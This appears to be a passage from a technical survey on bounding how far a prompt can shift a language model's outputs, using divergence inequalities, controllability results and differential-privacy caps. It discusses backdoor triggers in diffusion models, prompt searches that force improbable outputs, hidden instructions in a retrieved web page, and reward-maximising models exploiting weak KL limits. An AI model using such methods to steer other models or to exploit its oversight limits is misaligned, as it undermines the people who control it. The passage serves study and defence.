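The bound was very loose, with average total variation about 7% of the average bound, e/2. For the BF16 kernel, a logit change of 0.257 allows a total variation of 0.13 and a divergence of 0.033 nats, but the measured averages were 0.010 and 0.0008 nats. The bound depends on the largest change among 152,064 logits, while a few tokens have nearly all the probability. It can't be tightened in general, because some two-token distributions reach it exactly. The bound works as a guarantee, but measured divergences are a much better estimate of the actual noise.

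Rounding can change the top token only if s is at least as large as the gap between the two highest logits. The five kernels that used FP16 or BF16 with ordinary attention changed the top token only on questions where this gap was below 0.25, which were 39 of the 500. On those 39, the BF16 kernel in the table changed it 23% of the time. When the gap is this small, a researcher who counts changed answers can therefore mistake the effect of rounding for the effect of a prompt.

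A prompt effect of 1.68 nats is far above this noise, but an effect of 0.001 nats per token is not. If BF16 rounding affected later tokens as much as the first, it alone would add 0.8 nats over 1,000 tokens. Wu and Xu tested only first tokens and one model, so anyone measuring small effects should measure their own noise floor by comparing the model with itself on the same prompt.

Both sides of the comparison should run under realistic conditions. When Wu and Xu reran the same inputs, all nine kernels reproduced their own logits exactly, but changing the batch size from 1 to 50 produced a divergence of 0.0009 nats. Price and colleagues averaged repeated queries to separate random noise from real differences. The estimated distance between two settings kept falling to the floor when both silently ran the same attention software, but levelled off above it when the settings differed.

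Commercial services also change over time. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks and saw the log-probabilities fluctuate around their averages. They also checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found likely changes to the models or the systems that run them. For one provider, Fireworks, they found about two a year per endpoint. Runs with and without a prompt should therefore alternate, so that a change in the service does not look like an effect of the prompt.

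### Comparing each position separately

Instead of writing from left to right, a masked diffusion model starts with a blank answer, predicts every position at once, and then fills the positions in over several rounds. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-word example to show that a natural way to measure a prompt's effect, comparing the predictions at each position of the blank answer, can miss almost all of that effect.

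Suppose each word is "red" or "blue". Under P, the first word is equally likely to be either, and the second matches it 99% of the time. Under Q, the first word is also equally likely to be either, but the second differs from it 99% of the time. At each position, both models give "red" a probability of one half, so both per-position divergences are zero. The whole texts are nearly opposite. With ε for the 1% exception rate, their divergence is

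KL(P‖Q) = (1 − 2ε) log [(1 − ε)/ε] ≈ 4.50 nats

and their total variation distance is 0.98. The four-step procedure finds the difference because it reveals the first word before comparing predictions for the second. After "red", P predicts "red" with probability 0.99 and Q with probability 0.01.

The same mistake is possible with ordinary left-to-right models. Counting how often each word appears in second position, or averaging the predictions over all prefixes before comparing them, gives zero here too. The correct method is to compute the divergence at each prefix and then average the results.

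With exact probabilities, the per-position divergence can never exceed the divergence between whole texts, so a value above zero still shows that the distributions of whole texts differ. Wang and colleagues use it to find hidden triggers, words in a prompt that make a tampered model produce an attacker's chosen output. They mask one prompt word at a time and measure how much the predictions for the blank answer change. Combined with a test of how well each word fits its context, this caught 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A per-position comparison can detect these triggers because they make the model favor particular words.

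## From a measured difference to a limit on behaviour

A measured total variation distance limits how much the average of any bounded score can change. A measured KL divergence does too, because it limits total variation distance. These limits are useful for average behaviour over short texts, but they allow large increases in the probability of rare events.

### From total variation distance to the score

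For two distributions P and Q over the same texts, the difference between their average behaviour scores is

E_P[B] − E_Q[B] = Σ [P(y) − Q(y)] B(y)

Some texts are more probable under P, and the extra probability P gives them adds up to the total variation distance. The remaining texts lose the same amount, because both distributions sum to one. The average therefore changes most if every text that gains probability scores +1 and every text that loses it scores −1, or the reverse. In that case each group contributes the full total variation distance, so

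|E_P[B] − E_Q[B]| ≤ 2 × total variation

The Yes/No example reaches this limit. The total variation distance is 0.58, and the score falls from 0.96 to −0.20, a change of 1.16. The limit for any score is the width of its range times the total variation distance, so a score between 0 and 1 can move by at most 0.58 here.

### Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber

Pinsker's inequality, rearranged, turns a KL divergence into a limit on total variation distance, and so does the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

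Pinsker: total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives short proofs of both. For Pinsker's inequality, sort the texts into those that are more probable under P and the rest. Let p and q be the probabilities that P and Q give to the first group, so that p − q is the total variation distance. Merging texts into groups cannot raise the KL divergence, so the original divergence is at least that of the two groups, which can be written as an integral:

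KL ≥ ∫ (p − x) / [x(1 − x)] dx, for x from q to p

Since x(1 − x) is at most ¼, the integral is at least 4 ∫ (p − x) dx = 2(p − q)², which is Pinsker's inequality.

The proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality starts with the overlap between the distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of P(y) and Q(y) over all texts. This equals 1 − V, where V is the total variation distance, and the sum of the larger equals 1 + V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least (Σ √(P(y)Q(y)))². The sum inside the square is the average, under P, of e^(−L/2), where L = log(P(y)/Q(y)). The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so this sum is at least e^(−KL/2). Therefore 1 − V² ≥ e^(−KL), which rearranges to the inequality.

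According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter limit than Bretagnolle–Huber for divergences up to about 1.594 nats, and a looser one above that. From 2 nats upwards, Pinsker's limit is 1 or more, so it rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit stays below 1 for any finite divergence and is never more than √2 times Pinsker's.

Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so either KL divergence can limit it. For the Yes/No example, where the true distance is 0.58, the limits are:

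| | From KL(with‖without), 1.68 nats | From KL(without‖with), 0.81 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Pinsker's inequality gives the best limit when applied to the smaller divergence. It allows the score to change by at most 1.27, close to the actual 1.16. The larger divergence alone gives a limit of 1.80, so estimating both directions is worthwhile when both models' probabilities are available. Canonne also lists a refinement by Vajda that is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber and lowers its limit of 0.90 to 0.86, but the user has to solve it numerically.

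### Accumulation along a text

Longer texts give two models more room to differ. Li and colleagues limit the total variation distance between everything that two models have written before position t. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between their next-token predictions at any prefix, and let δ be the largest KL divergence. Two of their limits are

total variation ≤ (t − 1)ε

total variation ≤ √((t − 1)δ/2)

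The linear limit follows by induction, because each new token adds at most ε to the distance. The square-root limit follows from the chain rule, which caps the total KL divergence at (t − 1)δ, and then Pinsker's inequality. The same proofs work if the maxima are replaced by averages over the prefixes written by one model, which is useful in practice because a sample of texts can be used to estimate the average but not the maximum.

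The square-root limit usually stays below 1 for more tokens. With δ = 0.0001 nats and ε = 0.005, the linear limit reaches 1 after 200 tokens, while the square-root limit is still 0.45 after 4,095. The linear limit can be tighter when the models differ only on unlikely tokens, where Pinsker's inequality is loose. If one token has a probability of 0.0001 under one model and 0.01 under the other at every prefix, ε is 0.0099 and δ is 0.036 nats. After 50 tokens, the linear limit is 0.50 and the square-root limit is 0.95.

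At 0.01 nats per token, the limits grow quickly:

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 10 | above 1 | 0.99998 | almost 2 |

At 200 tokens, Pinsker's inequality doesn't limit the total variation distance. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits it to 0.93, but that is still enough to take a model's score from 0.96 down to −0.90, so the limit offers no practical reassurance.

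The actual distance can be much smaller. Suppose each token were a coin toss, fair under P and landing heads 57% of the time under Q. The KL divergence would be almost exactly 0.01 nats per toss, and the total variation distance after 200 tosses would be about 0.68. Even that distance would change the score by the full 1.36 only if the score exactly separated the texts more likely under P from those more likely under Q.

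Bretagnolle–Huber is more useful for the reverse question, how much text an observer needs to tell two models apart. If both models are equally likely beforehand, guessing correctly 99% of the time requires a total variation distance of at least 0.98. By Bretagnolle–Huber, the KL divergence must then be at least 3.23 nats, which takes 323 tokens at 0.01 nats each. Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum of only 193 tokens, and that minimum never exceeds 200, however accurate the observer has to be.

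The calculation only needs to include the text that determines the score. If the score covers a single 20-token sentence and both models start from the same prefix, the relevant divergence is 0.2 nats, and the score can change by at most 0.63. The length of the conversation before that sentence matters only through its effect on the per-token divergence. Adding up the divergence over the whole conversation gives a needlessly weak limit on the score of one sentence.

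### Rare events

The limits so far are nearly useless for rare events. If the total variation distance is 0.05, an event's probability could rise to about 5% from one in a million, or even from one in a trillion. KL divergence gives a tighter limit for such events, because a large rise from a small probability gives a large log ratio.

Let q be the probability of the event under Q, p its probability under P, and k a limit on KL(P‖Q). With all texts merged into "event" and "no event", the divergence is still at most k, so

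p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ k

The left-hand side equals p log(1/q), plus a term in log[1/(1 − q)] that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes–no outcome with probability p. That entropy is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Dropping the non-negative term gives p log(1/q) − log 2 ≤ k, and therefore

p ≤ (k + log 2) / log(1/q)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) derives this as a special case of a more general result. For an event with q of one in a million, log(1/q) is 13.8, so a limit of 1 nat gives p ≤ 1.69/13.8, or about 12%. Solving the original inequality numerically gives the exact maximum, 9.5%. Multiplying the probability of every text in the event by one factor, and that of every other text by another, can produce a distribution that reaches this maximum.

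| Limit on KL (nats) | Lower of Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber | Rare-event inequality | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 5.1% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 71% | 12% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 41% | 41% |

The simple inequality works well for large divergences but badly for small ones, because its log 2 term doesn't shrink with k. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give an alternative, p ≤ q + √(k/log(1/q)), which improves the bound in the first row to 2.7%. The numerical solution is better than either and takes no noticeable time to compute.

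Even the exact maximum allows a very large relative increase. With a limit of 0.01 nats, a one-in-a-million event can become nearly 1,600 times as likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a useful approximation, in which raising an event's probability from a very small q to a small α requires a divergence of about α log(α/q) nats. The divergence stays small because the log ratio, though large, is multiplied by α. Raising a one-in-a-million event to 1% requires about 0.09 nats by this formula, and the exact value is 0.08.

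Making the event rarer helps surprisingly little, because q appears only inside a logarithm. If the event's baseline probability is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, a limit of 1 nat still allows it to rise to 4.3%, compared with 9.5%. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the baseline. This is too optimistic unless k is a tiny fraction of log(1/q). They are right that KL is much better than total variation distance for this purpose.

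A KL limit protects much better against one particular long text than against a broad category of texts. Kwa and colleagues searched for the token sequences that a reward model, a program trained to grade answers, would score highest. Llama 2's chat model gave the highest-scoring sequence they found a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would differ from Llama 2 by more than 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Under a limit of 1 nat, the sequence's probability could not exceed 0.13%. A broad category, such as insulting replies, has no such protection because the texts in it may have a substantial total probability.

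The direction of the divergence matters more here than it did for the average score. If the 1-nat limit applies to KL(Q‖P) instead, the event's probability can rise from one in a million to 63%. The average is then taken under Q, which almost never produces the event, so the event's large log ratio adds almost nothing to the divergence. Cohen and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate a trusted source keeps only KL(source‖model) small, so the model may often do things that the source almost never does.

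A bounded score also hides how bad the rare texts are. Kwa and colleagues prove that if harm has no upper limit and its distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common, average harm can rise by any amount while the KL divergence stays as small as desired. They raise the probability that harm exceeds some level t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds about c to the average, and the divergence falls towards zero as t grows. For a score between −1 and +1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to √(2k), but that limit doesn't apply to harm that the score leaves out.

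### Limiting the worst log ratio

The alternative to an average is a limit on the log ratio of every text. Max-divergence, also called Rényi divergence of order infinity, is the largest log ratio on any text that P can produce:

D_max(P‖Q) = max log [P(y) / Q(y)]

If D_max is at most k, then P(y) ≤ e^k Q(y) for every text. Adding this up over all the texts in an event gives

p ≤ e^k q

With k = 1 nat, no event can become more than 2.72 times as likely. If the model runs a million times a day, an event that started with a one-in-a-million chance will therefore happen at most 2.72 times a day on average. A KL limit of the same size would allow about 95,000 occurrences a day. By the same argument, if harm is never negative, its average can rise by at most a factor of e^k, even if harm has no upper limit and a heavy tail.

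Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use max-divergence to limit copying. They compare a model with a "safe" one that never saw the copyrighted work in training. The safe model would reproduce a long passage only by accident, so multiplying that tiny probability by a fixed factor still leaves it tiny. They also prove when a KL limit gives similar protection. If the log ratio stays within a fraction r of its average, except with probability d, then

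p ≤ e^((1 + r)k) q + d

Because d is added to the limit, the limit can keep an event near one in a million only if d is also about one in a million, and a modest sample cannot establish that. The condition fails for the distribution that raises a one-in-a-million event to 9.5%. Its log ratio is 11.5 nats on 9.5% of texts and −0.1 on the rest, so the average is 1 nat even though no text has a log ratio near 1 nat.

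Max-divergence is much harder to measure, because the text with the largest log ratio may never appear in the sample. One solution is to derive a limit from the model's arithmetic. Wu and Xu prove that if the changes in a model's logits have a spread of s, no token's probability can change by more than a factor of e^s at the usual temperature. With the BF16 kernel, the largest logit change on any of their questions was 0.80, so s was at most 1.6 and the factor at most 4.9. The largest factor in 10,000 sampled tokens was 1.8. Another solution is to enforce a limit while generating text, but a guarantee that holds for every prompt may still limit only an average over outputs, as the KL budget in *Anchored Decoding* (2026) does.

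Worst-case limits also add up along a text. If each token's log ratio can reach 0.01 nats, the log ratio for a 200-token text can reach 2 nats, a factor of 7.4 in probability. After 1,000 tokens the factor can reach 22,000, and a one-in-a-million event could rise to 2.2%. A worst-case limit for a long text therefore has to apply to the whole text or be extremely small per token.

These limits all depend on the baseline probability q, which must be the probability in the situation under study. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a copyrighted passage and asks the model to print it. The safe model will also print it, so q is close to 1 and the limit allows the copying. Cohen and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations, an imitator with little relevant evidence has to give some probability to actions that the trusted source would never take. A model trained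 to maximise a reward can then exploit those actions with only a modest increase in KL divergence. A baseline probability measured on ordinary prompts may therefore be much too low for unusual ones.

KL divergence is the better choice for average tone, such as politeness over many replies. It is practical to estimate, and Pinsker's inequality turns a small value into a useful limit. Max-divergence would add little here, since a value of 1 nat limits the total variation distance to 0.63, compared with 0.71 for a KL divergence of 1 nat. For rare harm, max-divergence over the whole text is the right measure. If only a KL divergence is available, solving numerically for p at the relevant q gives a guarantee, but it will often be too weak to rely on.

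## Upper limits that hold for any prompt

Some limits on how much a prompt can change a model's output hold for every prompt, including those nobody has tried, whereas a limit derived from a measured divergence covers only the prompts used in the measurement. Some of the limits that hold for every prompt follow from the rules of probability, others follow from the finite size of a network, and developers can impose more by changing how a model generates text.

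### The surprisal and entropy ceilings

Let x be a prompt of n tokens, and let the event be something about the text that comes next, such as an insult in the following sentence. A model that writes from a blank page will occasionally produce x by itself and then the insult. Those texts are only some of the texts with an insult at that position, so

P(x) × P(event | x) ≤ P(event at that position)

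P(event | x) ≤ P(event at that position) / P(x)

The surprisal of a prompt is −log P(x), which is larger for less probable text. A prompt with a surprisal of S nats can multiply an event's probability by at most e^S:

| Surprisal of the prompt (nats) | Largest factor | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 1 million | 100% |
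| 40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | none |

The upper limit rules out nothing for this event at 13.8 nats or more, and a prompt at 2 nats per token reaches that threshold in seven tokens. The limit is useful for short, common openings but not for a page of instructions.

The formula can't be improved without more information, because it is exact when the event never follows any other prompt. It is also nearly exact in the Yes/No example. If the prompt is present half the time, the average probability of Yes is 0.31, so the ceiling is 0.31/0.5 = 0.62, and the true value is 0.60. The baseline has to be this average over everything that could come first. Using the model's 0.02 probability of Yes without the prompt would wrongly give a ceiling of 0.04. If a system prompt always comes first, both probabilities on the right-hand side should be conditional on it.

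The ceiling is the log(1/α) limit on a component in another form. What a model writes after n tokens is a mixture with one component for each possible prompt, and the component for x has weight P(x), so

KL( p(· | x) ‖ average over prompts ) ≤ −log P(x)

Averaging both sides over prompts gives a limit on average influence. The left-hand side becomes the mutual information between prompt and answer, and the right-hand side becomes the entropy of the prompt. Mutual information is symmetric, so the entropy of the answer, which limits susceptibility, is a second limit:

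average influence ≤ the smaller of H(prompt) and H(answer)

A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, so prompts of any length can influence it by at most that much on average. For long answers, the prompt's entropy is often the lower limit. A choice from Du and colleagues' pool of 600 contexts has an entropy of at most 6.4 nats, and each token from Qwen's vocabulary adds at most 11.9.

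Both limits depend on the model's own probability of writing each prompt, but users don't choose prompts according to that probability. Someone can type a 40-nat prompt a thousand times a day, or search for the prompt with the largest effect. If the average probability of Yes is 0.001, the entropy of the answer limits average influence to 0.008 nats, but a prompt that makes Yes certain has a divergence of 6.9 nats.

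The same algebra works with frequencies from a service's logs, which is probably its most practical use. If a prompt makes up 1% of requests, and one in 10,000 of all replies contains the event, then at most 1% of the replies to that prompt contain it. The logs give no limit for a prompt that nobody has sent yet.

### Reachable sets and the self-attention theorem

Control theory, a branch of engineering, studies how inputs steer a system, such as how an autopilot's commands steer an aircraft. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi et al., 2023) applies it to language models. The state of the system is all the text so far, and at each step either the user or the model adds a token. Some of the text, such as an unfinished sentence, is imposed. The user can't change it but can put a prompt in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that at least one prompt produces under greedy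 decoding. A model is controllable if this set contains every possible output, whatever the imposed text.

Nobody can check every output, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version of controllability. Given a dataset of imposed texts and target outputs, a model is k-ε controllable if prompts of at most k tokens can reach all but a fraction ε of the targets.

Their self-attention control theorem identifies some outputs that a short prompt cannot reach. Self-attention is the part of a transformer, the usual design for language models, in which tokens exchange information. Each token's new vector is a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from all the tokens. For one imposed token, let a be the average over the imposed text alone, and let g be the total weight of that text before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A prompt adds an average b of its own value vectors,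 with total weight w:

output = (g a + w b) / (g + w)

Suppose the target output is y*. Any part of a that is perpendicular to y* has to cancel against b. The prompt cannot do this if that part, a⊥, is too long:

‖a⊥‖ > k e^c σ_v M / g

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Here σ_v is that value for the matrix that produces the value vectors, and M is the length of the longest prompt embedding, so no prompt token can contribute a value vector longer than σ_v M. The constant c comes from the largest singular values of the two matrices that set the attention weights, and e^c is the most weight one prompt token can receive. The right-hand side is therefore the largest possible effect of k prompt tokens, relative to the weight of the imposed text.

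The theorem is correct but very loose. If prompt tokens and imposed tokens have embeddings of the same maximum length, then m imposed tokens have a total weight g of at most m e^c, and a⊥ is no longer than σ_v M. Substituting these bounds shows that the condition can hold only if k is smaller than m, so the theorem can't exclude any output once the prompt is as long as the imposed text.

A prompt usually stops working much sooner than the bound allows, because e^c assumes perfect alignment between vectors that are rarely aligned. If c is 10 and the imposed tokens have weights near 1, the formula allows one prompt token to outweigh 22,000 imposed ones. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when a few singular values are much larger than the rest. The bound also covers only one attention layer and one exact output vector, while many different vectors lead to the same next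 token.

The rest of the transformer can remove this ceiling altogether. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study layers that normalise their input x, apply a continuous function f, and add the original input back:

output = f(norm(x)) + x

A layer that outputs x + f(norm(x)) can produce any target y if some input x satisfies x = y − f(norm(x)). Normalised vectors have bounded length, so f(norm(x)) is bounded too, and the right-hand side maps any large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some point unchanged, and that point is the required input. Every layer of this kind can therefore produce any output, and so can a stack of them.

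The theorem shows that this architecture does not limit the vectors a network can produce if the input vectors can be chosen freely and with unlimited precision. A written prompt can use only the fixed list of vectors that represent tokens, so the theorem does not show that a suitable prompt exists.

### Counting the outputs

When precision is finite and outputs are long, there is again an upper limit on how many outputs prompts can reach. A vocabulary of K tokens allows K^k prompts of k tokens and K^n outputs of n tokens. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so prompts of k tokens can reach at most a fraction K^(k−n) of the outputs. With Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, prompts can reach at most one output in 151,643 if the output is even one token longer than the prompt.

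Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend this count to prompts made of arbitrary vectors. If each vector has d coordinates, stays within a radius r, and the network cannot distinguish inputs closer than s, then k vectors have at most (1 + 2r/s)^(dk) distinguishable settings. Some outputs of n tokens must be out of reach when

n > k × d log(1 + 2r/s) / log K

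Beyond that length, the upper limit on the reachable fraction shrinks by a factor of K with each extra token.

To test this, they froze a model's weights and optimised between one and five prompt vectors to make the model reproduce a target string exactly. They used 20 targets at each length, from books and from random tokens. Success stayed high up to a certain length, then dropped sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. For book text, the formula's slope was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured slope in seven models. More realistic assumptions about which vectors the models use, and how much space each token takes up, reduced this ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8. The true gap may be smaller still, since the optimiser may have missed some solutions.

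This bound is tight given how little information about the model it uses, but it limits the number of reachable outputs without identifying them. Nearly all long strings are gibberish, so a harmful 20-token sentence can easily be reachable even if the bound excludes most strings. Under random sampling, no prompt of the given length can give a probability above 50% to a string that greedy decoding can't reach. If one did, each token in the string would have a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, and greedy decoding would produce the string.

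Meyer and colleagues also derive an upper limit that holds for prompts of any length, under a stronger assumption about precision. As support, they report that models trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. This evidence is weak because, with 1,000 coordinates and a radius no larger than the precision, the formula's threshold is more than 10⁶⁹⁰ tokens. Something else must explain the failures, probably that the models were never trained on longer strings.

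A model's output layer can also prevent a token from ever getting the highest score. This may happen if the token's output vector lies inside the region spanned by the other tokens' vectors. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) discusses this problem, known as the softmax bottleneck, but says that models can probably still predict every token in practice.

### What experiments can reach

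In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested how much room the ceilings leave. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used an automatic search for prompts of up to 10 tokens that made a chosen token the most probable continuation. Success rates were:

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
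| One of the model's 75 most probable | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Drawn uniformly from the whole ranking | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The true-token test used 5,000 passages for each of the smaller models and 500 for the largest. The uniform test used 616 pairs. Among the targets that the search reached in the uniform test, the required prompt length hardly depended on how improbable the target had been. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least probable tokens the most probable.

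These figures are lower bounds on what is reachable. A target may be reachable even if the search failed to find a prompt for it, because the search tried only a tiny part of all possible prompts. The true share of uniformly drawn tokens that are reachable could be anywhere from 46% to 100%.

The results are consistent with the surprisal ceiling. Tokens picked at random from Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 have an average surprisal of at least 11.1 nats each, so ten of them average at least 111 nats in total. Prompts found by automatic search are not random, but they are usually improbable enough that the ceiling doesn't limit their effect.

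More recent work has moved from single tokens to properties of whole replies. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, sample prompts from a chosen distribution and record which outcomes appear. If an outcome has a probability of at least p, the chance of missing it in m samples is at most (1 − p)^m. For N possible outcomes, the chance of missing any of them is at most δ if m is at least N and

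m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With 10 outcomes, p = 5% and δ = 5%, this takes 104 samples. If an outcome never appears in them, we can be 95% confident that these prompts produce it less than 5% of the time. Bhargava and colleagues' method can't give an upper limit like this, but the limit holds only for the chosen distribution of prompts, and a prompt outside it may still produce the outcome.

In one test, researchers asked models for stories at a given level of formality from 0 to 1 and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it from at least 90% of the opening messages, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested level by about 0.25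 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The researchers had checked by hand that some prompts do produce the extreme levels, so the failures show how poorly ordinary requests work, not that those levels are unreachable.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines controllability differently. It considers only "meaningful" sentences, those that can be assembled from fragments of text on the internet, and requires that some starting text make the model produce the target with a probability close to 1. Bhargava and colleagues allow any string of tokens as a prompt or a target, and the target only has to be the most probable option. Under their definition, a token with a probability of 30% counts as reached if every other token is below 30%, but it would fail the test in *Taming AI Bots*.

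Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable among meaningful sentences. Their conclusion requires that, with the rest of the context fixed, changing one particular token always changes the output, and that every output can be produced by some choice of that token. This condition is very demanding, since real models often give the same answer after a one-word change. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also notes that the assumptions are strong, and adds that the chance of reaching a given meaning may be negligible in practice.

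### Capping the influence of a context

Developers can create a much firmer ceiling by controlling how a model uses its context. The usual framework is differential privacy, which limits how much one piece of data can change a program's output. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) applies it to examples in a prompt. If D and D′ are two sets of examples that differ in one item, every event must satisfy

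P(event | D) ≤ e^ε P(event | D′) + δ

With δ = 0 this is a limit on max-divergence, and a small δ allows for rare exceptions. One common method divides the examples among many separate prompts, collects the model's answer to each one as a vote, and adds random noise to the vote count. Each example appears in only one prompt, so removing it changes at most one vote. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) points out that the result has to be better than the model's answer with no examples, because that answer already protects them perfectly. Long answers are harder to protect. For methods that work token by token, the privacy loss grows with the length of the text, according to *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026).

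Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, cap the influence of marked passages, such as the names in a legal document, while a model paraphrases it. For each new token, the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the model on the document without the marked passage, which gives a prediction Q.
2. Run it again with the passage, which gives a prediction P.
3. Find the largest λ between 0 and 1 for which the mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q stays within a divergence budget b of Q.
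4. Sample the next token from that mixture.

The algorithm checks the Rényi divergence of order 2, log Σ P(y)²/Q(y), in both directions. This divergence never falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the right λ. In the Yes/No example, a budget of 0.1 gives λ = 0.08, and the prompt can raise the probability of Yes from 2% to only 6.5%, instead of 60%. Rényi divergence limits the probability of rare events more tightly than KL divergence but less tightly than max-divergence. At a budget of 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million token can rise to 0.03%, compared with 1.2% under a KL limit of the same size.

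The guarantee for a text of T tokens with one marked passage is

ε = 2bT + log(1/δ)

Dividing the sensitive text into several groups and averaging their mixtures lowers ε for each group, but each group requires an extra run of the model for every token.

In tests with Qwen 2.5 7B on European court cases, ε ranged from 16 to 66. Even ε = 16 allows an event to become 8.9 million times as likely, so the formal guarantee is weak for a whole document. Protection was much better in practice. In the strongest test, an attacker choosing among five candidates for the hidden text was right 26% to 29% of the time. The rate was 63% for an unprotected paraphrase and 28% when the model never saw the sensitive text.

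The cap removed most of the benefit of seeing the sensitive text. Thareja and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the original document better and has a minimum of 1. Perplexity was 1.03 with full access, 1.46 with the sensitive text removed, and between 1.43 and 1.46 under the cap. In nats per token, the loosest cap recovered only about 7% of the loss caused by removing the text. Another model compared the paraphrases and rated those from the loosest cap better than those from removal 56% of the time, and those from the strictest cap better 45% of the time.

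The method seems more useful when the marked text is untrustworthy and losing its influence matters less. The same team marked a retrieved web passage that contained hidden instructions. The instructions worked at least 90% of the time on an unprotected model, but never at the three budgets the team reported. The cap applies only to marked text, so any text left unmarked keeps its full influence.

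### Staying close to a safe model

Near-access-freeness is the copyright standard from Vyas and colleagues, which keeps a model within a divergence budget of their "safe" model on every prompt. *Anchored Decoding* enforces this with a weighted geometric mean of the two models' predictions:

mixture ∝ safe^w × risky^(1−w)

At each token, the algorithm uses the smallest w that keeps the KL divergence from the safe model within the budget. It saves unused budget for later tokens, and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like text that the risky model has memorised. By the chain rule, the token budgets add up to a limit on the KL divergence for the whole text.

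The tests used budgets of 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total. Budgets this large can limit little except how often the model copies one long passage. If the safe model gives a passage a log-probability of −600, the rare-event inequality limits the chance of copying it to at most 3.4% with a total budget of 20 nats and 33% with 200 nats.

The loss of quality was moderate. *Anchored Decoding* combined Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, the best results were 53% of claims supported in written biographies and 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 9% and 3.0 for the safe model alone. Text generation was about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone. A version that limits max-divergence instead of KL divergence gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual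 accuracy.

Near-access-freeness does not protect against copying if a prompt makes the safe model copy too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this standard and still enable verbatim copying, because the guarantee does not cover a series of prompts, or even a single prompt built from a work's uncopyrightable ideas.

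## How a few sentences can bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf and colleagues prove that if a model has a badly behaved component, however small, then under certain conditions some prompt can make the whole model behave almost as badly as that component. An upper limit on a prompt's influence can't show this, because it doesn't show that any prompt comes close to the limit. The length of the prompt grows only with the logarithm of the component's rarity, so a component a thousand times rarer may need only one or two more sentences. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds, after the expected behaviour score.

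### A prompt as evidence about components

The framework writes the model P as a mixture of two components:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the rest of the model, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Wolf and colleagues motivate the formula with training data, which come from many sources. Each source has its own distribution of text, and the model is a weighted sum of these distributions. We can then sort the sources into two groups and add up the weights in each.

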